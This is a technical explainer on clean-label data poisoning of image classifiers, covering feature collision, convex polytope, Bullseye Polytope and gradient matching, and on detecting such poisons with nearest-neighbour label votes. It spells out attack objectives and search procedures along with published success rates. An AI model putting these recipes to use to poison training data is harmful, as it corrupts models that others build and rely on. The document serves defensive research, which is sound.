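# Detecting clean-label and feature-collision data poisons in feature space

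## What a clean-label poison is and what a detector must do

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker slips a small number of doctored examples into the data the victim will train on, without tampering with the model itself. Most research concerns image classifiers, whose builders often collect pictures from the web faster than anyone could check them. An attacker can get doctored pictures into a dataset without breaking into a system. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to.

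A clean-label poison is a training example that an attacker has altered but whose label is still correct. For example, an image labeled "frog" still looks like a frog to a person, but the attacker has slightly changed its pixels so that the trained model misclassifies an input the attacker chose. Carefully checking labels can reveal a dirty-label poison, which has a wrong label, but not a clean-label one.

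### The airplane and the frogs

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the standard example. It uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes that include airplanes and frogs. The attacker wants the victim's classifier to label one particular airplane photograph a frog, but can neither alter that photograph nor choose anyone's labels. So the attacker slightly alters 50 frog photographs and leaves them where the victim will collect them. Whoever labels these photographs correctly labels them as frogs. If the attack works, the retrained classifier labels the airplane a frog and treats other pictures much as before.

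The airplane photograph is the *target*. The frogs are the *base class*. The attacker makes the poisons from frog images, keeps the frog label on them, and wants the model to classify the target as a frog. (Papers on backdoors often use "target class" for the attacker's desired label, which here would be frog.) The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 120 can take any value from 112 to 128.

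A clean-label poison must still look like its label, but how much the image may change is partly convention. Shafahi and colleagues set no hard cap in the frog experiments. They penalised distance from the original frog and also blended in a copy of the airplane at 30% opacity. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) later showed a cat that the same kind of attack had distorted beyond recognition, and they proposed ε = 8 as a common limit.

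A classifier of this kind has two parts. Everything up to the penultimate layer is the *feature extractor*, φ, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its *feature vector*. In InceptionV3, a well-known image network, this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear classifier that separates the vectors with flat boundaries. The vectors lie in the *feature space*, where two images that look nothing alike to a person can be close together. *Feature collision*, the method behind the poisoned frogs, alters a frog image until its feature vector is close to the airplane's. *Gradient matching*, a later method, alters the frog images so that training on them moves the network's weights in a direction that would misclassify the airplane.

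### Labels and triggers

An attacker who could choose labels would not need a clean-label poison. As Shafahi and colleagues note, the attacker could add the airplane itself to the training set with the label "frog" and let the network memorise it. FLIP is an extreme dirty-label attack that changes only labels and no pixels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports using FLIP to change 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The trained network then classified 99.7% of the test images from one class as the attacker's chosen class when a faint wave pattern was added to them. A defender can look for FLIP by checking whether each image's label fits, but this check misses the poison frogs because their labels are correct.

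The wave pattern in FLIP is a *trigger*, and an attack that relies on one is a *backdoor*. The attacker alters the training data, then adds the trigger at test time to any input they want misclassified. In a *triggerless* attack, the attacker leaves the airplane photograph unaltered, but the attack is specific to that photograph. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' re-creation of the frog experiment, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, but in only 7% when they mirrored the target photograph left to right.

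A poison can be correctly labelled whether or not it uses a trigger. In a *clean-label backdoor*, the poisons are correctly labelled images from the class the attacker wants the network to predict, and they teach the network to associate a trigger with that class. The literature does not always distinguish "clean-label" from "feature-collision". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups them under one heading, although gradient matching keeps its labels clean without making features collide.

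### Three ways of training the victim

Published success rates for these attacks run from about 1% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from how the victim trains.

In *linear transfer learning*, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes φ, and trains only the last layer. If φ is a public network, the attacker can download it and compute exactly where every poison will lie. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with InceptionV3 on dogs and fish, adding one poison to 1,800 clean images, and repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target. All 1,099 attacks succeeded. Because φ is frozen, the poison stays beside the target during training. The last layer can fit the poison's label only by rotating its boundary, by 23 degrees on average, which also puts the target on the wrong side. The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights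 for 1,801 training examples, which, as Shafahi and colleagues note, guarantees that it can fit them all.

*End-to-end fine-tuning* also starts from pretrained weights but lets every layer change. A single poisoned frog failed here because the early layers adjusted and moved the poison's feature vector back among the frogs, so the airplane stayed with the airplanes. Fifty frogs with the faint airplane blended in succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the airplanes that the network had been least sure about. In these runs the airplane's feature vector moved over to the frogs, while the boundary hardly moved. Schwarzschild and colleagues got a higher success rate of 92% when they re-created the attack, but it dropped to 51% once the victim trained with random crops and mirror images, as nearly everybody does.

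In *training from scratch*, the network starts from random weights, and φ does not exist until the victim has trained on the poisons, so the attacker must approximate it with a stand-in. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared attacks at ε = 8 with 1% of the training images poisoned, over 100 trials per test. Bullseye Polytope, in the second row, is related to feature collision but surrounds the target with several poisons.

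| Attack | Linear transfer, attacker knows φ | Linear transfer, attacker does not know φ | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

In the last column, collision attacks almost never succeed, but gradient matching succeeds 26% of the time. That figure may understate its effectiveness because it averages over three network designs, and the attacker had access to only one of them. Han and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's design and measured 75% success at the same budget, although over just 20 trials.

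Whether the feature extractor φ is frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch matters as much for detection as it does for the attack. If φ is frozen, a defender who runs the training images through it finds the poisons where the attacker placed them in feature space. After fine-tuning or training from scratch, the poisons may have moved, and the φ that the defender inspects has been partly shaped by them.

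### What accuracy and inspection miss

Measuring a trained model's accuracy on held-out test images is nearly useless for detecting these attacks. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so misclassifying one more image lowers accuracy by only 0.0001. Han and colleagues found that the standard deviation in accuracy between runs of the same experiment was six to nine times that much. At ε = 8, feature collision succeeded in 15% of their trials and Bullseye Polytope in 100%, but the undefended models had nearly the same mean accuracy, 0.9460 and 0.9457 respectively. Across all three triggerless attacks and all three budgets they tried, mean accuracy stayed between 0.9455 and 0.9491. The check also misses backdoors, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

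The best evidence on whether people can spot poisons by eye comes from a study in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022; published at USENIX Security 2023), a paper mainly about an automatic filter. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each of 16 attacks, and poisoned 100 images in every set. Forty-eight annotators from three data-labelling companies took part. Three annotators reviewed each set, and none saw more than one set. For each image, they saw the label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched it.

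The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the labels, 10.8% across the ten attacks that changed both image and label, and over 86% across the five attacks that changed only the image. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%.

The annotators, who knew they were looking for manipulated data, also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images over the whole study, or about 82 in a set of 900. If that rate held for the image-only attacks, an annotator's list of suspects would have contained about 82 clean images and at most 14 poisons.

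The result is narrower than citations of it suggest, though. All five image-only attacks were clean-label backdoors, and three of them were variants of one method, Narcissus. No annotator saw a poisoned frog or any other triggerless poison. Han and colleagues cite the study as showing that inspection is unreliable for the attacks they examine, but only one of their seven attacks, Narcissus, was among the study's image-only ones. Collision and gradient-matching poisons with a similar budget may well be about as hard to see, but that is a guess. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that an ordinary frog can look like a smudge, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how well people would do at higher resolution.

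### The detector's task

A detector therefore has to work from the data. In the threat model that Han and colleagues set out, the defender holds a training set that may contain poisons and does not know how many there are, which attack produced them, what the budget was, which image is the target or which class is the base class. The detector deletes the examples it finds suspicious, and the victim trains on the remainder. (Some methods assume a little more, such as a few examples that an expert has already checked.)

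Four measures describe how well a detector performed. *Recall* is the share of the poisons that it deleted, and *precision* is the share of the deleted examples that were poisons. The other two are the *attack success rate* and the *test accuracy* after retraining the model on the remaining examples.

None of them is enough on its own. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes. Ten of the images in the frog class are poisons, and the attack needs at least seven of them to work.

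| What the filter deletes | Recall | Precision | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, both poisons | 20% | 100% | succeeds | unchanged |
| 400 images at random | about 40% | about 1% | usually fails | lower |
| All 100 images labelled "frog" | 100% | 10% | fails | no frog recognised |

The first filter has perfect precision but gives no protection, and the last has perfect recall but ruins the model. The random filter usually stops the attack by thinning out the poisons, although it has no information about where they are. Someone who reported only attack success would call it a good defence.

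A real defence can behave much like the random filter. Han and colleagues tested EPIC, which drops examples whose training gradients are isolated from the rest, on 50,000 images that included 500 gradient-matching poisons at ε = 16. Attack success fell from 95% to 5%. EPIC deleted about 20,200 images, 40% of the data, but on average only 60 of them were poisons. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 200. About 440 poisons were still in the data when the attack failed, so the drop in success did not come from detecting them.

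EPIC may not have caused all of the drop in attack success. In the same trials, Deep k-NN, which compares each example's label with those of its neighbours in feature space, deleted only 225 images, 39 of them poisons, yet attack success still fell to 10% and accuracy fell from 0.9486 to 0.9007. Deleting fewer than one image in 200 is very unlikely to lower accuracy by almost five points, so the retrained models probably differed from the undefended ones in something besides the deletions. Retraining on the unfiltered data with identical settings would show how much of the drop in attack success was due to each filter.

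A detector can also score well and still leave the attack working. Dey and Islam had two methods delete the same number of images from a CIFAR-10 set poisoned by FLIP, an attack meant to make the model classify dogs as cats. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen poison as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example. After retraining, the attack still succeeded on 67.3% of triggered images with the method that scored 0.959, but on only 25.7% with the one that scored 0.951. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a filter deletes only from the top. FLIP is a dirty-label attack, so those percentages are little evidence about clean-label attacks such as Poison Frogs, but AUROC has the same weakness there. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a detector can rank nearly every poison above nearly every clean image and still fill its first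 thousand deletions mostly with clean ones.

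## How collision poisons are placed around the target

An attacker who has the victim's frozen feature extractor φ can choose a point in feature space and search for an altered image that φ maps to it. Feature collision places every poison at the target's point. Two later attacks, convex polytope and Bullseye Polytope, spread the poisons around the target, so no poison has to match the target's features as closely.

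### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues make a poison p from a base image b (a frog) and the target t (the airplane) by solving

p = argminₓ ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here argminₓ means "the image x that makes the following expression smallest". The term ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² is the squared distance between x and the airplane in feature space, and it is zero when their feature vectors are identical. The term ‖x − b‖² is the squared distance between x and the original frog in pixel space, and it keeps the poison looking like a frog. The number β sets how strongly the expression penalizes changes to the pixels. Lowering β lets the poison's features move closer to the airplane's but makes the changes to the picture more visible.

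The search starts from the untouched frog and alternates two steps. A gradient step changes the pixels in the direction that shrinks the feature distance fastest. The algorithm then replaces the result x̂ with (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ), where λ is the step size. This weighted average moves the picture part of the way back toward the original frog, b. In the dog-and-fish experiments, the search ran for at most 1,000 rounds and stopped early once the poison came within 3 units of the target. Shafahi and colleagues took that threshold from the smallest distance between any two training images.

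A variant replaces the β penalty with a hard perturbation limit by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value after every gradient step. With ε = 2, the dog-and-fish attack still succeeded every time. The hidden-trigger backdoor also uses this variant, but its poisons collide with a picture that carries the trigger.

If the victim will fine-tune every layer, the attacker first blends the target image t into each base image b, replacing b with γt + (1 − γ)b. Shafahi and colleagues used γ = 0.3 when the base images were frogs. They also took a successful 50-poison attack on one airplane image and removed its parts one at a time. The attack failed without the blend, without the feature collision, and when all 50 poisons were made from a single frog image.

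A collision has to match every entry of the target's feature vector, which puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on each picture. The task is even harder for an attacker who does not know φ, because the poison must collide in several substitute networks at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, using photographs of hooks and a target photograph of a fish. The search made the target visible in the poisons, with a fish's tail in one hook picture and almost a whole fish in another.

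### Convex polytope

Zhu and colleagues' own attack drops the requirement that each poison match the target. It only requires some weighted average of the poisons to match. For k poisons p₁, …, pₖ and one network, the attacker minimises

‖φ(t) − Σⱼ cⱼφ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φ(t)‖²

over both the poisons and the weights cⱼ. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, and every poison must stay within the budget ε. The points that such weights can reach form the *convex hull* of the poisons, which is a line segment for two poisons and a triangle for three that are not in line. The expression is zero when the target lies anywhere in the hull.

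Dividing by ‖φ(t)‖² makes the distance relative to the length of the target's vector, which matters when the attacker sums the expression over several substitute networks, because their features differ in scale. Each network gets its own set of weights on the poisons, so the target may sit in a different part of each hull. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels, clips them to the budget and repeats.

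The hull is useful to the attacker because a linear classifier that labels every poison "frog" must label everything between them "frog" as well. Write sᵢ(z) for the classifier's frog score at the point z minus its score for some other class i, so that z gets the label "frog" when sᵢ(z) is positive for every i. The proof takes two lines:

1. The classifier is linear and the weights sum to one, so sᵢ(Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ) = Σⱼ cⱼsᵢ(zⱼ).
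2. Every sᵢ(zⱼ) is positive and no weight is negative, so the sum is positive for every i.

Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the hull, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "frog" and the target something else. The attack therefore works against every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "frog" if and only if the target is in the hull.

### An example with coordinates

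Suppose the feature vectors have two entries. The training set contains clean frogs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and clean airplanes at (3.5, 0), (5, 2) and (5, −2). The target is an airplane at (3, 0) that is not in the training set. The victim fits a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, as a support vector machine does. In every case below, the boundary is a vertical line, and the victim classifies points to its left as frogs. The attacker adds two poisons labeled "frog".

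| Poisons | Distance of each from the target | Boundary at | Label of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.75 | airplane |
| (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) | about 1 | 2.75 | airplane |
| (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) | 0.1 | 3.25 | frog |
| (3, 2) and (3, −2) | 2 | 3.25 | frog |

The poisons at 2 have not fully collided with the target. They move the boundary one unit to the right, but it stops just short of the target. The boundary lies halfway between the poisons and the airplane at 3.5, so it passes the target only if the poisons are beyond 2.5, which puts them closer to the target than that airplane is.

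The poisons at (3, 2) and (3, −2) are twice as far from the target as the ones that failed, but they succeed because the target is their midpoint. Zhu and colleagues also illustrate that being close to the target is not enough, with a drawing in which the two poisons are the closest training points to the target and the classifier still labels it correctly.

### Bullseye Polytope

The convex polytope objective reaches zero as soon as the target enters the hull, even at its edge. For example, if the target is at (3, 0) and the poisons are at (3, −0.1) and (3, 3.9), weights of 0.975 and 0.025 make their average exactly the target, so the attacker's search has nothing left to improve. But the victim's network may differ a little from the attacker's copy. If it placed the target half a unit lower, at (3, −0.5), the target would fall outside the hull and the proof would no longer cover it. With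 poisons at (3, 2) and (3, −2), the target would still be well inside.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix this by making all the weights equal. The attacker minimises

‖φ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φ(t)‖²

under the same pixel budget. This is zero only when the target lies at the poisons' average, their centre of mass. There are no weights left to search for, so the attack is also much faster: 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes on average, against 1,002 for convex polytope.

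To check that centring caused the higher success rates, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The more even sets generally did better, especially against network designs that the attacker had not used. The researchers also found that convex polytope's weights became uneven as soon as the search began, so some of its poisons contributed little.

With equal weights, the objective looks deceptively like feature collision with several poisons. Zhu and colleagues even describe collision as a special case of their own objective with the weights fixed at 1/k. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, and a standard identity shows why. Write m for the average of the poisons' feature vectors. Then

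(1/k) Σⱼ ‖φ(pⱼ) − φ(t)‖² = ‖m − φ(t)‖² + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖φ(pⱼ) − m‖²

A collision attack minimises the left side, apart from constant factors. On the right, ‖m − φ(t)‖² is the squared distance from the poisons' average to the target, and the remaining term measures how widely the poisons scatter. A collision attack has to shrink both terms, while Bullseye Polytope shrinks only the first, so its poisons can scatter as widely as the pixel budget allows.

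### How often the attacks succeed

The earlier linear-transfer results for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope come from a benchmark in which Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested convex polytope. The victim froze the features that a ResNet-18, a common image network, had learned from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. It then trained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class, including 25 poisons with ε = 8. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the published poisons on another ResNet-18 whose weights the attacker had never seen. The last column gives Schwarzschild and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, which has more classes, where the attacker had 250 poisons and knew φ.

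| Attack | CIFAR-10, attacker knows φ | CIFAR-10, same design but unseen weights | TinyImageNet, attacker knows φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 49% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 100% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest when the attacker knows φ. The order of collision and convex polytope is uncertain. With 100 trials per test, 22% and 33% each have a standard error of four to five points, and the paper's appendix gives 16% and 24% for what appears to be the same test. Collision did better than convex polytope on TinyImageNet. It also did better on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisons, equal to the number of images in the base class, succeeding in 93% of trials compared with 49% for convex polytope.

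When the attacker has not seen the victim's weights, the three attacks perform too similarly to rank. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture but not its weights gains very little from a collision computed on a single network.

Attackers can do better by preparing more carefully. Zhu and colleagues made their poisons against 18 substitute networks at once, trained on the same images as the victim's network, with ε at about 25. In their experiments, the poisons were instead ships and the target was a frog. With five poisons among 500 images, convex polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight victim networks. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely different images from the same dataset, the success rates of convex polytope and Bullseye Polytope both fell to between 20% and 25%.

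When the victim fine-tuned every layer, the hull also moved, and convex polytope succeeded less than 5% of the time. To address this, Zhu and colleagues applied the objective to the outputs of several layers at once, which raised success above 60% against every victim whose architecture was among the substitute models. Bullseye Polytope uses the same method.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that individual attacks failed mainly because clean images from the target's own class lay close to it in the victim's feature space, like the airplane at (3.5, 0) in the example. In most of these failures, the victim's classifier also put a few of the poisons in the target's class. Across their trials with five Bullseye poisons, the trained models classified only 84% of the poisons under their own label. The hull argument's guarantee requires 100%, so it often did not apply. Using ten poisons instead of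 five raised the success rate from 42.5% to 57.75%, although the poisons' average generally came no closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues think the extra poisons helped by outnumbering the target's clean neighbours.

### When the budget leaves a collision unfinished

Limiting pixel changes also limits how far an image can move in feature space. If no image within ε of the frog has features close to the airplane's, the search returns the closest one it finds, and the poison ends up somewhere between the two classes.

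Aghakhani and colleagues measured the effect by giving five Bullseye poisons different budgets. They used pixel values from 0 to 1, which this report converts to the 0-to-255 scale.

| ε | Attack success | Poisons that the trained model gave their own label |
|---|---|---|
| about 2.5 | 4.5% | 96% |
| about 8 | 33% | 82% |
| about 25 | 42.5% | 84% |

At the smallest budget, the models fit the poisons easily, probably because the poisons were still close to the ships in feature space, so the classifier could label them correctly without moving its boundary much. Raising the budget beyond about 13 made almost no difference, because by then the obstacle was the target's clean neighbours.

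In the fine-tuning version of the frog experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a cap of ε = 8 cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. The poisons' failure to fully reach the target in feature space probably explains only part of that drop. The attack also needed an airplane blended into the frog at 30% opacity, which changes a pixel by more than 8 wherever the two pictures differ by more than 27, so a cap measured from the clean frog would remove much of the blend.

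The same ε can also have very different effects on different pictures. A budget of 2 was enough for the dog-and-fish attack, whose photographs had far more pixels to adjust than a CIFAR-10 image.

### What surrounds a poison

A finished collision leaves correctly labelled frogs among the airplanes in feature space. The target is not in the training set, so the training images nearest to a poison are clean airplanes and other poisons. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) set out to detect this mismatch of labels in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. The mismatch is less clear if the target belongs to none of the victim's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets for a classifier that had no flower class, and no single class surrounded those poisons.

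Collision poisons also cluster together. If each lies within distance r of the target, no two can be more than 2r apart. In the coordinate example, the poisons at (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) are 0.2 apart, while the nearest clean airplane is about half a unit away. Each poison's closest neighbour is therefore another "frog", so a detector has to check enough neighbours to include the airplanes beyond the poisons.

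The location of any one poison is less certain in the hull attacks. A classifier trained on clean data labels the target "airplane". If it labelled every poison "frog", it would have to label the target "frog" too, so at least one poison must lie outside the frog region. Convex Polytope guarantees nothing beyond this, and poisons with tiny weights can stay in the frog region. Bullseye Polytope weights the poisons equally, so the average of their scores must equal the target's score. The poisons are therefore, on average, as far into the airplane region as the target is.

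In practice, Bullseye poisons lie far from the rest of their class. When five of the 50 ships in the training set were poisons, the five ships farthest from the class average were almost always the poisons. The poisons also seem to cluster together, though the objective does not require it. With ten poisons, 57% of the Bullseye poisons had a nearest neighbour with the same label, compared with 24% of the convex polytope poisons. That neighbour was probably another poison, since clean ships were mostly far away, but the published counts do not distinguish poisons from clean ships.

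All of this assumes that the poisons reached their intended positions. An unfinished collision is a weaker attack, but it can still work on an isolated target. Without the airplane at (3.5, 0), the clean boundary in the example moves to 2.5, and the target is still classified as an airplane. Adding the two poisons that stopped at (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) shifts the boundary to 3.5, and the target is then classified as a frog, even though both poisons are on the frogs' side of the clean boundary and closer to the clean frogs than to any airplane.

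## The nearest-neighbour label test

A poisoned frog that has fully collided with the airplane is correctly labelled as a frog, but its feature vector is close to the airplane's. Shafahi and colleagues note that a network trained only on clean data would classify it as an airplane. The nearest-neighbour label test checks for this mismatch between label and features. It deletes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among the images with the closest feature vectors, regardless of what the picture actually shows.

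Researchers first used this test to find labelling errors, and it treats a clean-label poison as if it were one. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, trace the idea to a 1972 paper by Wilson, who discarded training examples whose labels disagreed with their three nearest neighbours. They revived it for neural networks and found that it cleaned mislabelled datasets about as well as, or better than, most of the specialised methods they compared it with. They also suggest sending flagged examples to a human reviewer instead of deleting them. That is sensible for labelling errors, but a reviewer shown a poisoned image of a frog labelled "frog" will see nothing wrong and return it to the training set.

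Bahri and colleagues could take their features from a network already trained on the wrong labels. This is risky with collision poisons because fine-tuning can move them back among the frogs, as it did with the single poisoned frog. Their neighbours would then share their label, and the test would miss them. The defender needs features from a network that has not yet learned to classify the poisons as frogs, but someone training from scratch on suspect data has no such network.

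### How the vote works

The version that Peri and colleagues tested in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* has five steps:

1. Run every training image through φ and store its feature vector.
2. For each image, find the k other images whose vectors are closest, by ordinary straight-line distance.
3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Keep the image if its own label has the highest count or ties for the highest. Otherwise, delete it.
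5. Train the model on the images that remain.

The winning label needs more votes than any other label, but not a majority. Every vote uses the full original training set, so deleting one image never changes the result for another. The test keeps the image whenever there is a tie.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section illustrates the rule. The training set has clean frogs at (0, 2) and (0, −2), clean airplanes at (3.5, 0), (5, 2) and (5, −2), and two poisons labelled "frog" at (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1). The table shows the votes on either poison and on the clean airplane next to them.

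| k | Votes on a poison | Result | Votes on the airplane at (3.5, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 frog | kept | 1 frog | deleted |
| 2 | 1 frog, 1 airplane | kept | 2 frogs | deleted |
| 3 | 1 frog, 2 airplanes | deleted | 2 frogs, 1 airplane | deleted |
| 4 | 1 frog, 3 airplanes | deleted | 2 frogs, 2 airplanes | kept |
| 6 | 3 frogs, 3 airplanes | kept | 4 frogs, 2 airplanes | deleted |

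With k = 1, the test keeps both poisons, because each is the other's nearest neighbour, and deletes the clean airplane that was protecting the target. With k = 4, it deletes only the two poisons. With k = 6, every other image in the set is counted as a neighbour, so the result depends only on how many images each class has.

### How large k has to be

Suppose the attacker has placed n poisons so tightly around the target that each is closer to the others than to any clean image, and that only airplanes lie beyond them. A poison then has n − 1 fellow poisons among its neighbours, and the other k − (n − 1) neighbours are airplanes. The test deletes the poison if the airplanes have more votes:

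k − (n − 1) > n − 1, which means k ≥ 2n − 1.

With five poisons, k has to be at least 9:

| k | Frog votes (fellow poisons) | Airplane votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | kept |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | kept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | kept, because of the tie |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | deleted |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | deleted |

This is the worst case for the defender. If the five poisons are more scattered, k = 3 may delete those with at least two airplanes among their three nearest neighbours. At k = 10, the poisons' arrangement does not matter. Peri and colleagues state the condition as k > 2n, which is slightly stricter than necessary if an image does not count as its own neighbour. The defender does not need to know n, only a number that n is unlikely to exceed.

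The derivation assumes that the clean neighbours all belong to one class. If a poison's ten neighbours are four fellow poisons, three airplanes and three birds, "frog" wins with four votes and the poison stays, even though six neighbours have other labels. When the clean neighbours are split evenly between m classes, the largest of those classes is certain to outnumber the poisons only if k > (m + 1)(n − 1). Peri and colleagues found that neighbourhoods usually contained just two classes, the base class and the target's class, so the simpler condition generally held.

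The same arithmetic sets an upper limit on k. In a class of N clean images that sit close together, each image has N − 1 neighbours from its own class. While k is no more than 2N − 2, images from outside the class can at best tie with those neighbours. From 2N − 1 upward, another class can outvote them, and the test may start deleting clean images. If every other image in a balanced dataset votes, each image's own class has one vote fewer than every other class, because the image does not vote for itself, and the test deletes everything. A suitable k is therefore large compared with the number of poisons and small compared with twice the class size. With five poisons and 50 images per class, any k from 9 to 98 satisfies both conditions.

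An upper limit on the number of poisons is essential here, as a theorem of Bahri and colleagues shows. They prove that, for two classes and an arbitrary set of wrongly labelled points, the vote identifies the wrong labels with high probability if k lies within a certain range. The guarantee excludes points where the two labels are almost equally likely to be correct. The top of the range for k is proportional to S^D times the number of clean examples, where S is the smallest distance between any two wrongly labelled points and D is the number of dimensions. If S halves, the defender needs 2^D times as many clean examples to keep the same upper limit on k.

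Collision poisons lie almost on top of one another in a feature space of hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem guarantees essentially nothing about them. The theorem covers neighbourhoods small enough to keep the wrong labels apart, whereas Deep k-NN uses a neighbourhood large enough to contain all the poisons and some clean images as well. This works for five poisons, or 50, if the class is large enough. Bahri and colleagues simulated the effect of crowding when k stays fixed. They placed 100 wrongly labelled points on a square grid among correctly labelled ones and classified new points by a vote of the ten nearest neighbours. As they shrank the grid, accuracy fell, and they needed more clean examples to restore it.

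### The trials of 2020

Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against the feature collision and convex polytope attacks, using the networks and training settings from the papers that introduced them. Both trials included only poison sets that had already succeeded against an undefended model.

For feature collision, the researchers made 16 sets of 50 poisons, each blended with a faint copy of the target as in the original frog experiments. The network was a small version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on clean data until it stopped improving. They added the poisons to the clean data, ran the test with k = 5,000 (the number of CIFAR-10 training images per class), and fine-tuned the network on the remaining images. The test removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. None of the 16 attacks succeeded afterwards, and the network's test accuracy was 74.6%, about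 what it achieves without poisoning.

Peri and colleagues made 102 sets of five poisons for the convex polytope attack. The victim trained a network on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then adapted it to 500 others, 50 from each class, some of them poisoned. They repeated the trial with eight network designs, two of which the attacker had not used to make the poisons. Each victim filtered the images with its own φ. With k = 50, the test deleted all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Every attack failed, and average test accuracy was 93.9%.

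Thinning out the data could not have produced these results. As a control, Peri and colleagues deleted about a tenth of the images at random, which stopped only 12.5% of the collision attacks and 33.2% of the polytope attacks. Deep k-NN deleted far fewer images and stopped them all. (Their centroid and one-class SVM filters, which look for outliers within a class, did worse against feature collision.)

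The recall figures still need care. Fifty poisons made for one airplane are not 50 independent tests, and 16 attacks without a failure would not be very surprising even if the true failure rate were 10%. Choosing only successful attacks also favours the test, since poisons that worked have probably reached the part of feature space where the vote can detect them. A defender may not mind missing poisons that don't work, but these figures give little evidence of how often the test catches poisons that stopped short of that region.

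The test deleted clean images seven times as often in the polytope trial as in the collision trial. The networks' training data is a likelier cause than the convex polytope poisons, to which Peri and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms. In the collision trial, the network had already trained on the images that the test was filtering. Shafahi and colleagues reported 100% training accuracy for this design, so almost every clean image sat well inside its own class. In the polytope trial, the 500 images were new to the network, and a network that misclassifies about 6% of new images will also put some new images in the wrong part of feature space.

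If that is right, 4.3% is the more realistic figure, because a defender who already has a network trained on a clean copy of the same dataset has little need for a filter. Precision is also low in both trials. At 4.3%, the test deletes about 21 clean images along with the five poisons. At 0.6%, it deletes about 300 clean images along with 50 poisons, assuming the first trial used the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images.

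### Choosing k and evening out the classes

Peri and colleagues also varied k in the polytope experiment, with five poisoned ships, a frog as the target and 50 images per class. The defence came close to its best success rate at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and reached 100% for all eight networks once k exceeded the class size of 50. Test accuracy was highest for k between 10 and 100, then fell slightly when k exceeded 100 and sharply when it exceeded 200. The decline begins at about the upper limit of 2N − 2, which is 98 here. It is gradual at first, presumably because the extra neighbours come from several classes and no single class yet has enough votes to win.

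The paper recommends setting k between one and two times the number of images per class, or per largest class if the sizes differ. A combined score for missed poisons and wrongly deleted images was best in that range. The defender also doesn't need to know the number of poisons, n, to choose k this way. If k equals the class size N, the vote can handle a tight cluster of up to about N/2 poisons, so an attacker would have to poison about half a class to defeat it by numbers alone.

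A small fixed k gives much less protection. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes a defence for vehicles that jointly train one model. For each example labelled "benign", the defence measures the share of "malicious" labels among its 11 nearest neighbours and uses this as one of several scores. It then relabels the likely poisons and removes only extreme outliers. If the defence relied on a simple majority of those neighbours, seven poisons packed together would be enough to pass.

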